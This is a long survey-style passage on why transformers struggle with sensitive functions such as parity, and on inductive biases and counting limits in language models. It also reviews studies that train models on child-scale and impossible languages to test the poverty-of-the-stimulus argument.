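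Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty by the shape of the loss landscape, in which height is the network's error and each weight is a horizontal direction. Training moves downhill towards a minimum. A small change to the weights makes little difference in a wide minimum but raises the error sharply in a steep, narrow one. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long inputs, any weights with which a transformer computes a highly sensitive function sit in a very steep minimum.

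Soft attention averages over many positions, so in a long input a single bit usually has only a small effect on the result. Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify that small effect. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero. But a small random change to the weights usually moves the spread away from zero and removes most of the amplification.

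To measure steepness, Hahn and Rofin change all the weights slightly in a random direction and take the average squared change in the output. Suppose the two possible outputs are +1 and −1. As inputs get longer, this steepness is at least about

average sensitivity / n

however small the change to the weights. The bound assumes that the network's vectors are more than 12 times as long as it has layers, and it omits a correction that shrinks rapidly as the vectors get longer. For parity, the ratio is n/n = 1. This is the same error as a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority, the ratio is about 1/√n, which approaches zero, so the theorem does not require a steep minimum.

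Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30, and steepness rose with length for parity but hardly changed for majority. When a network learned parity on 25 bits, its error suddenly fell to zero and steepness jumped at the same moment.

Transformers can therefore sometimes learn parity at a fixed, short length. Hahn and Rofin averaged those 25-bit results over 39 successful runs and discarded the runs that failed. Their networks could attend in both directions, whereas those of Altabaa and colleagues could attend only to earlier positions and trained for 2,048 steps. The failure at eight bits under one training procedure therefore does not show that eight-bit parity is unlearnable. The theorem does not settle whether it is learnable, because it applies only in the limit of long inputs and describes the loss landscape rather than the path that training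 takes through it.

Average sensitivity is also only a partial explanation. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* considers the function that returns the first bit. Its average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first bit changes the answer on every input, so the paper's proof that transformers cannot learn parity on long inputs also covers this function. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn it well in practice, so the proof may apply only to inputs far longer than those people have tested.

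A loss landscape can also be difficult without misleading valleys. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of network, which combines its inputs in pairs through a tree. It proves that parity has no false minima of a certain kind in this network. Even so, gradient descent can't learn, in a reasonable number of steps, the whole class of parities, in which any subset of the bits may count.

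Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. For the string 1011, a model can write the running parities 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit, so each step's sensitivity stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that the minima for this version of the task were still shallow at string lengths of around 300.

### Tasks rescued by a change in training

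Small transformers could not learn to check whether a list of links contains a given link from a single yes-or-no label at the end. Altabaa and colleagues then labelled every link according to whether it matched the given one. With these extra labels, the network solved the task at every size except 128, where its best score was 87%. One version trained on short lists also worked at size 256.

The extra labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the new version also moved the query from the end of the list to the beginning. These transformers can attend only to earlier positions, so in the original version they processed every link before the query was available. Either way, a transformer of this size can do the task, and the original difficulty was in learning it.

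Positional encodings have a similar effect on length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tests this by training transformers on sequences of up to 16 symbols, where each output is the symbol three places earlier. A transformer with rotary encoding still scored 100% at length 48. Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between them depends on the distance separating them. A transformer that learned a separate vector for each position fell to 37%, close to the 16/48 it would score by getting only the positions seen in training right.

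Relative distance helps a model generalize to longer sequences only if the required distance stays the same. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves a version of this for a single attention head that uses position alone. Looking one place back works at any length, but copying a whole sequence does not, because the distance between a symbol and its copy grows with the sequence. Induction can still work, since the head can search for a matching symbol at any distance.

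No single positional encoding was best for every task in the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues. Sinusoidal encodings (fixed wave patterns added to the input) worked for looking up an item at one of the first 20 positions, and relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. The task with one type of bracket and unlimited depth was learned only without positional encoding, and then in only one run in five, with one of the 27 combinations. The same task had counted as hard in the first test, which used only rotary encoding.

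*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) found a similar trade-off in artificial languages. Rotary encoding usually beat no positional encoding when the rule depended on the immediately preceding symbol, but it did worse when the rule depended on whether something had occurred at any earlier point. A positional encoding is therefore an inductive bias, and choosing one for a new task requires some idea of what the solution looks like.

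### The preference for simple functions

The difficulty with parity is an extreme case of spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first during training. Any function that varies along a line can be written as a sum of waves. Slowly varying functions use mostly low-frequency waves, and functions with sharp or rapid changes need high-frequency ones.

For functions of bits, parities take the place of waves. If each bit is +1 or −1, multiplying some of the bits together gives their parity, and every function is a weighted sum of such products. For example, the majority of three bits is

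½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A product of more bits corresponds to a higher frequency. The average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. Here the sum is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, which matches the value from counting flips. The parity of n bits is a single product of all n, so it has the highest possible frequency. Hahn and Rofin therefore describe the preference for low sensitivity as the counterpart of spectral bias for sequences.

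They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 values of random ten-bit functions and had them predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was larger when the training set was smaller.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect this to errors on new inputs. They derive an upper limit on the error, assuming that training finds a solution at least as flat as one they construct by hand. For parity, the limit grows exponentially with input length when the model answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it uses a chain of thought. A high upper limit does not prove that the error is high, but these limits fit the experiments.

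Spectral bias describes the order in which networks learn things during training, whereas the preference that Teney and colleagues found is already present in untrained networks. They call it the Neural Redshift, after the shift of light towards lower frequencies. To see whether it affects trained networks, they used a task in which the network has to determine whether the sum of several whole numbers, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. A smaller M makes the correct answer alternate more rapidly as the sum grows.

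Networks with ReLU units solved the task for M = 10 but not for M = 7 or M = 4. On those two versions, they could fit the training examples perfectly, unlike the transformers trained on parity, but gave wrong answers on new ones. Some networks with other units solved all three versions once Teney and colleagues adjusted a multiplier in front of each unit. The best multiplier was larger for the more rapidly varying versions.

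This is good evidence that the activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its input into an output, helps set the preference. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) supports this mathematically by deriving how strongly networks with one layer of hidden units penalize each frequency. With ReLU units, the penalty grows as the fourth power of the frequency, so doubling the frequency makes the penalty 16 times larger. With units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1, it grows as the square, so doubling the frequency makes it only four times larger. Other parts of the network also affect the preference. Teney and colleagues found that layer normalization and connections that skip a layer strengthen the preference for simplicity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, weakens it.

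A preference for simple functions helps a network when the data are noisy, because noise is complicated and the network is slower to fit it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds that transformers have this advantage on noisy parity problems that depend on only a few of the input bits. The same preference makes them bad at learning some complex features when a simpler shortcut is available.

A network that relies on a shortcut can also reach high training accuracy, which hides its failure to learn the intended task. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits, so that during training a network could get the right answer from either the digit or the colour. They then made one of the two random in the test images to find out which the network had used. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Those with a moderate preference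 were best at reading the digit, and those biased towards complex functions did worse. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives other cases in which a preference for simplicity does harm, such as representing sharp edges in images.

### Pretrained language models

Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. With reasoning turned off, the models succeeded reliably only when the task was to detect a single item, such as a zero among ones or a particular link in a list.

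They failed at size 128 on majority and on looking up the symbol at a stated position, both of which small transformers had learned. But they could check a list for a link, which small transformers could not learn without extra help. All these models are believed to be transformers, so architecture alone does not explain this pattern. Altabaa and colleagues include tokenization and training data among the possible causes. The comparison is also uneven, because the small networks had up to 65,536 examples of a single task.

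GPT-5 did much better when it could write intermediate steps, solving most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and checking whether three stated bits were all ones. The bracket failures may be due to the answer format, which at size 128 requires a list of 257 sets of legal next symbols. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of space in 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on the format, but excluding these answers would not have changed the grades.

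Newer models were available by the time these results appeared in October 2026, and other studies have tested some of them on related tasks. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models reliably followed data through five or six hops without a chain of thought. This test differs from k-hop induction, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

The distinction between answering immediately and reasoning has become less clear. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. These tokens contain nothing about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. On one task, they raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0%. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, although restrictions on how researchers could prompt it may have affected that result.

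Counting is still difficult for recent models, with or without reasoning. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. In half of the measurements, the limit of reliable counting was 50 items or fewer, and the highest limit was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted reliably up to 317. Accuracy usually collapsed over a narrow range of lengths, and changing the repeated symbol or the separator could change the limit severalfold.

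Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero. They suggest that a written note helps only if the model can find the place in the text it refers to, which is impossible when all the items look the same. Reasoning did help the models track objects, a task in which each intermediate state has a name. In six open models, a simple calculation on the early layers' vectors could still detect that longer sequences contained more items, even when the model could no longer count them correctly. The later layers no longer turned that signal into the right number.

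## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

The sentences a child hears while learning English fit many different grammars. Nativists argue that children could not find the right one without innate knowledge of language. Researchers can now test part of this claim by training language models, which have no grammar built in, on a similar amount of text. The models are trained on 10 to 100 million words, and 100 million is roughly what a person has heard by early adolescence.

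### The argument, step by step

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1960s. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in five steps. English yes/no questions are the standard example. To turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question, a speaker moves *can* to the front and says "Can the boy who has talked read?"

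1. The child has to choose one rule from many. One candidate is to front the main auxiliary, the helping verb of the main clause (*can*). Another is to front the first auxiliary in the sentence (*has*), which would give "Has the boy who talked can read?"
2. What the child hears does not rule out the wrong candidates. In most questions the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules turn "Those are your checkers" into "Are those your checkers?"
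3. Children still arrive at the right rule.
4. A learner with no bias specific to language seems to have no reliable way of choosing it.
5. Children must therefore have such a bias.

The third step rests on experiments such as Crain and Nakayama's in 1987. Children aged three to five made many mistakes in that experiment, but most of the mistakes repeated the main auxiliary, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" The children very rarely moved the wrong auxiliary to the front. Adults seldom explain which sentences are ungrammatical, so children learn mainly from positive examples, which is the situation that Gold's learnability theorem addresses.

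The second step has attracted more criticism. In 2002 Pullum and Scholz found questions that separate the two rules in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Legate and Yang replied that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, which may be too few to learn from. Some nativists also think people give the example too much weight. According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues answered in 2011 that it was only meant to explain the argument to the general public.

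### Indirect evidence and the first network tests

Empiricists also reply that, even without the decisive questions, other sentences might teach a child that grammar works with phrases and not with word order. In "My walrus by the yaks does read", for instance, the verb agrees with *walrus*, although *yaks* is closer. A child who noticed this could expect questions to depend on phrases too.

It is hard to tell from a list of sentences whether such evidence is enough. Lan, Chemla and Katzir point out in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* that a search for such evidence may miss sentences that a general-purpose learner could use, or count sentences that it would treat as noise. Training a network on the whole corpus avoids this problem, provided the network has no relevant bias of its own.

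McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on artificial English with a vocabulary of 75 words. The training questions were consistent with fronting either the main auxiliary or the first auxiliary, and the test questions showed which rule a network had learned. Two kinds of recurrent network usually fronted the main auxiliary, but they failed a second test, in which a verb had to agree with its subject rather than the nearest noun. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence passed both tests, scoring 99% and 94%. When the trees were wrong, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

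McCoy and colleagues also tried indirect evidence. They trained one network on both questions and agreement, using agreement examples that fit only the rule based on phrases. The network then fronted the main auxiliary in 9% of the test questions, up from 1%. A learner can use evidence about one task for the other only if it treats questions and agreement as parts of one system, which is itself an inductive bias.

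These sentences were much simpler than real speech. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, therefore trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech to North American children. They then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to six versions of each test question. In more than 70% of cases, the most probable version depended at least partly on word order. The models most often assigned the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", an error that children very rarely make.

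In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions. They almost always chose the correct first word for ordinary questions. When the first auxiliary in a sentence was not the main one, they moved the first to the front more often than the main one, though the choice also depended on which auxiliaries the sentence contained. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learning to predict speech to children well is not enough to find the right rule. The results leave open whether some other general-purpose learner would find it, but the researchers consider a built-in preference for hierarchy more likely.

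### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues extended these tests to four phenomena with a benchmark called PoSH-Bench, which has nine subcategories, each with 500 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it in one respect.

| Phenomenon | Subcategories | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 3 | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
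| Islands | 3 | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | 2 | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* | 1 | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot normally be moved out of, such as the clause beginning with *after*. Binding concerns which noun a word like *herself* can refer to. The last rule allows "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", because *who* is the one laughing.

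The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher average probability per token, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison has to be within a pair because probability depends on much more than grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives the example of "Snails died the old", which is about 64 times as probable under GPT-2 as "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical but uses rarer words. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired.

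Yang and colleagues trained models on corpora of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words children hear by age five range from 6 to 60 million. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest was simple written English. The largest corpus contained more writing.

To test what models learn from indirect evidence, the researchers removed sentences that directly support the right rule for question formation or binding. Their filter was deliberately broad and caught 0.22% of sentences for question formation and 0.067% for binding. A matching corpus kept these sentences at their natural rate. The other two phenomena had no such direct evidence to remove. The researchers used only an unfiltered version of the 100-million-word corpus, because young children hear fewer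 words than that.

### Scores by phenomenon

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The 10, 30 and 50 million word corpora are the filtered ones.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 30M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
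| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 43.4 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from the corpus. It has no means of representing a clause.

Transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. More text improved their scores on islands and binding, but their scores on question formation stayed close to chance and were no longer significantly above it at 100 million words. They got 57.7% right with relative clauses like "who did read the book" and 47.9% with clauses like "who the boy did see", which children also find harder.

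Putting the direct evidence back changed the transformers' scores for question formation by less than two percentage points at every size. This fits Legate and Yang's claim that such sentences are too rare to matter, at least for this kind of learner. *Wanna* scores were 9 to 13 points lower with the restored sentences, although the filter had not targeted *wanna*. This difference is hard to interpret because each condition had three runs and the results varied widely between them.

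The source of the text mattered more for some phenomena. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on question formation at every size, reaching 60.4% at 100 million words. Wikipedia's sentences are about three times as long, which may give a model more examples of nested clauses. But *wanna* rarely occurs in Wikipedia, and the 10-million-word Wikipedia model got only 25.6% of the *wanna* pairs right.

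Transformers can learn the question rule from enough text. GPT-2 has the same design as the larger models in these experiments, and it scored 78.7% after training on 40 gigabytes of text. When asked which sentence was grammatical, GPT-5.4 got at least 96.8% right in every question subcategory. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had already found that GPT-4 judged such questions without error in English and Norwegian. The limit at child scale therefore comes mainly from the data, not from what the architecture can express.

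### What a correct choice shows

Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores as a sign that transformers learn hierarchical rules from indirect evidence. The 5-gram results make this doubtful for two of the phenomena, because local word sequences are evidently enough to produce such scores. Trained on the same 10 million words, the 5-gram model scored 60.7% on question formation, five points more than the transformer, and 77.4% on *wanna*, about the same as the transformer.

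A model may also be able to judge the *wanna* pairs correctly without having learned the contraction rule they are meant to test. It could reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" just because *laugh* takes no object. Yang and colleagues avoided the more obvious comparison, between *wanna* and *want to*, because *want to* is much more common, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

Islands and binding give better evidence that models learn more than local sequences. On binding, the 5-gram model was usually below chance, while the transformer improved steadily and reached 73.1% at 100 million words. But that score combines 91.1% on the subcategory that includes pairs like the one in the table, where the nearest noun is the right one for *herself*, with only 55.1% on pairs that added another noun of the wrong gender, as a possessor or inside a relative clause.

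A pair also tests only the two sentences in it. PoSH-Bench's question pairs do not include the error that Yedetore and colleagues found most often, "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" The score does not reflect how close the two probabilities were, so it cannot show whether a model was nearly undecided on the pairs it got wrong. Yedetore and colleagues regard success on such tests as necessary for human-like learning but not sufficient, since a model that passes may have found a shortcut.

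### How children compare

Yang and colleagues collected results from earlier experiments with children. The table compares them with the scores of the transformer, again trained on the filtered corpora of 10 and 50 million words. A complex noun phrase here is one that contains a relative clause, and an adjunct is an added clause such as "after seeing Jack".

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M |
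|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 73.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Complex noun phrase islands | 55.3% (ages 3–4) | 92.5% (ages 4–5) | 37.4% | 41.6% | 65.4% |
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 57.5% (ages 4–4½) | 89.4% (ages 6–6½) | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |

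The percentages are not directly comparable because children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning, and guessing would not have given them 50%. The younger group's 38% on question formation may therefore represent more knowledge than the transformer's 55.7%. Comparing how performance changed with experience is more informative. Children improved greatly within a year or two on three of the four phenomena, while the transformer needed more text for a smaller gain or did not improve at all. The exception is adjunct islands, on which the model did well at 50 million words.

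Word counts also understate how much language the models are exposed to. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, note that most studies of this kind train for 3 to 10 passes through the corpus, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Some researchers defend the repetition by arguing that people can return to remembered sentences, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating the two as equivalent. The main PoSH-Bench experiments allowed up to about 100 passes through the smallest corpus, although training ended earlier if the model stopped improving.

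### Three added biases

If transformers need more data than children, a better inductive bias might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three, using a small transformer and 10 million words:

- Nested-bracket pretraining: the model first trained for 2,000 steps on strings of several types of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. This was meant to give it a weak preference for nested structure.
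- Tree-guided attention: a parser worked out the grammatical links between the words of each training sentence, and training pushed the model's attention towards words that were close in the resulting tree.
- Early recency: a penalty made it harder for the model to attend to distant words at first, imitating a young child's limited memory. The penalty shrank by 40% with each pass. For a word ten places back, it fell from 6 in the first pass to about 0.06 in the tenth. A penalty of 6 divides a word's weight by about 400 relative to a word with no penalty, and one of 0.06 hardly changes it.

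Tree-guided attention did best on three broader tests of English grammar, followed by early recency. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where the best version combined bracket pretraining with early recency. No single bias helped with everything, and none consistently closed the gap with children.

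Yang and colleagues tested only one way of building in each preference and did not search for the best settings, so other ways might work better. The tree-guided model's parser supplied an analysis of every training sentence, and the network that succeeded in McCoy and colleagues' experiments similarly received the correct trees. A child would have to work out the trees without that help. McCoy and colleagues suggest that intonation and meaning could serve as clues. If so, children might be born with a tendency to use such clues rather than with knowledge of particular trees.

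### What follows for nativists and empiricists

Futrell and Mahowald describe language models as proofs of concept for theories in which people learn grammar from use. Large models show that a learner can acquire much of syntax without built-in grammatical rules. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about small amounts of data, and *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that no child learns from trillions of sentences. Evidence from models trained on as many words as a child hears only partly supports the empiricist side. Transformers make progress on syntactic islands and some binding pairs, but they still do about as poorly on question formation as nativists would expect.

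Lan and colleagues make the nativist case with harder sentences, in response to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who concluded in 2024 that networks learn how question words work, including islands. Lan and colleagues tested an exception to the island rule. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because *who* belongs after *talking to*, inside an island. Removing *you* leaves a second gap after *annoy* and makes the sentence acceptable. Linguists call the gap inside the island a parasitic gap. A related construction, across-the-board movement, has a gap in each of two joined phrases, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon."

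Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such sentences. Apart from GPT-3, no model preferred the grammatical continuation in more than 18.1% of parasitic-gap pairs or 30.1% of across-the-board pairs. These low scores might reflect a general preference for *you*, which is a very common word. They therefore also measured whether having *who* earlier in the sentence, instead of *that*, increased the model's preference for a gap. Only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well on this measure, and both had been trained on as many words as a child would hear in thousands of years.

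The failures could still be due to weak learners rather than poor data. To test this, Lan and colleagues added a few hundred sentences generated from templates to a Wikipedia corpus and retrained a transformer. Its score on the second measure rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement. The network could evidently learn much more with more examples, which supports the claim that ordinary text contains too few. But this was a single training run, and the added sentences resembled the test sentences, though they were simpler. Lan and colleagues call the conclusion tentative because the original corpus may contain other evidence that a better learner could use.

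Even if children need a bias that transformers lack, that bias might not be specific to language, a question Lan and colleagues explicitly leave aside. The text-only corpora also omit intonation, gestures and the child's surroundings, all of which might help a child learn language. Sight cannot be essential, though, because blind children learn language too.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary. They note that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia got the same score on BLiMP, a broad test of English grammar. If a model learns equally well from an encyclopedia and from conversations with toddlers, it probably isn't learning the way a child does. Its successes are then weaker evidence against innate grammar, and its failures are a poor guide to what children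 could learn without it.

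## Language models trained on languages no human speaks

Noam Chomsky's best-known criticism of language models is that they learn too much. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that an innate universal grammar limits the languages people can acquire, while programs such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language equally easily. If they are right, we can't infer anything about human language from a model's success with English, because the model would have done just as well with a language that no child could learn.

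The no-free-lunch argument shows that no learner can do equally well on every conceivable language. The question is whether the languages that are hard for models to learn are also hard for people.

### How to make an impossible language

In this debate, an impossible language is an artificial language that breaks patterns linguists believe all human languages share. One such pattern is that grammatical rules depend on phrases, not on counting words. For example, linguists know of no language that marks a verb by adding a word exactly four places after it.

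To make such a language, researchers apply a rule to every sentence in a corpus. They then train identical models on the original and altered versions and compare their learning curves, which show how the error on new sentences falls during training. The usual measure of error is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

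Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, illustrate their alterations with a sentence about a bookshelf. The table shows two of them.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Even–odd shuffle | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Marker after four words | He clean his very messy bookshelf S. |

The shuffle works on tokens, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf*. The rule numbers the sentence's nine tokens from 0 and puts all the even-numbered ones before the odd-numbered ones. The other rule removes the ending of *cleans* and puts S, for singular, four words after the verb. Adding a marker changes the perplexity by itself, so this version should be compared with "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", where S comes directly after the verb.

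### The first two experiments

The only experiment that Chomsky and his co-authors cited was by Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether the networks expected a singular or a plural verb after a given subject. In three altered corpora, they inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence and changed what followed:

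- Reversal turned "The man whose dog barks likes apples" into "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks".
- Repetition inserted 23 copies of a random word before the sentence continued.
- Vocabulary shuffling replaced each later word with another, using one fixed list of substitutions.

The networks chose the right verb form in 79.3% of cases on both ordinary English and the reversed version. They scored 73.2% with repetition and 75.6% with the shuffled vocabulary, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no preference for human-like grammar. But they averaged only a few training runs, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also tested only subject-verb agreement, which is a small part of a language.

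Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, on original and shuffled versions of an English corpus of about 100 million words, with five runs for each version. They used perplexity to measure how well the models learned each language as a whole. Perplexity was lower for unaltered English than for any shuffled version throughout training. It was highest when every sentence was shuffled at random, and second highest when each sentence length had its own fixed shuffle, so that all ten-token sentences followed one arbitrary order and all eleven-token sentences another. Shuffling tokens only within small windows raised perplexity less, and the smaller the window, the lower the perplexity.

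Reversed sentences were only slightly harder for GPT-2 to learn than their controls, and the versions with counted markers hardly differed from their own controls. Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at how well the model predicted the markers alone. GPT-2 learned to predict a marker in the right place under the counting rules too, but less confidently than when the marker came directly after the verb. It did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words, which makes sense because its input consists of tokens.

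They also examined how the models solved this task. They replaced vectors computed for a singular subject with those for a plural one and checked whether the predicted marker changed. In all three versions, information about number moved from the subject's position to the last position before the marker. The model with the natural rule developed this mechanism earlier in training.

### Results from more languages

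Both experiments used only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages, and on shuffled and reversed versions of each. In 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant.

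Perplexity did not cleanly separate real languages from altered ones when the comparison spanned different languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled within windows of three tokens. A simple classifier that used perplexity to sort real languages from altered ones reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) obtained a more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They applied six alterations to each of nine languages and compared each altered version with the real language. The real language was easier for the models on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

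| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | 12 | 9 |
| Training text per language | About 100 million words | About 10 million words in English | 90 million tokens |
| Tokenizer | Ready-made | Ready-made for each language | Splits text at spaces |
| Runs per version | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Main result | English easier than altered versions | Real language easier in 11 of 12 | Real language easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

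The effect varied widely between alterations, which the overall count doesn't show. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder, while reversing whole sentences and swapping only the first and third tokens each made just two harder. In the count, a tiny difference in one direction also cancels a large one in the other. The reported computing time, about 81 hours at roughly an hour per experiment, suggests one run for each of the 81 datasets, so small differences could be due to chance.

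Ziv and colleagues also compared variation between languages with variation between versions of the same language. Each language had a perplexity close to that of its own altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, had higher perplexity than every version of every other language. A model that separated possible from impossible languages should have grouped the real languages together.

They acknowledge that their results may differ from earlier ones because of their tokenizer, their training data or the lack of a warm-up period, in which training starts with small steps. But they argue that if such details can reverse the ranking, learning curves are a poor guide to which languages are possible. This is a serious problem for attempts to explain the world's languages from small differences in perplexity, though less so for the large and repeated effect of long-range shuffling.

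Architecture may also matter. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than reversed English, while LSTMs showed little difference between the two. This would fit the earlier LSTM results, but Wang and Ma trained only one model in each condition.

### Are the hard languages merely more complex?

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, November 2025) argued that the impossible languages models found difficult should not count as evidence that they learn like humans. A language with randomly shuffled words has no word order to learn. A language with a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many arbitrary languages, and any theory would predict that learning many is harder than learning one. Models learned several other impossible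 languages almost as easily as English, which Bowers and Mitchell regard as refuting the claim that language models are models of human learning.

They also question the evidence from implausible languages, which break common tendencies but might still be learnable. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their altered corpora may contain more noise than the originals, which could explain part or all of the difference in difficulty.

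The objection is right about random shuffles. Five different tokens have 120 possible orders, so random shuffling adds about 6.9 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. High perplexity on a randomly shuffled language therefore does not show that the model learned it badly.

Reversible rules are different, because they add no randomness. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, used this to compare languages that are equally unpredictable overall but differ in how much nearby tokens reveal. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol when only the previous m − 1 symbols are available:

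Hₘ = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

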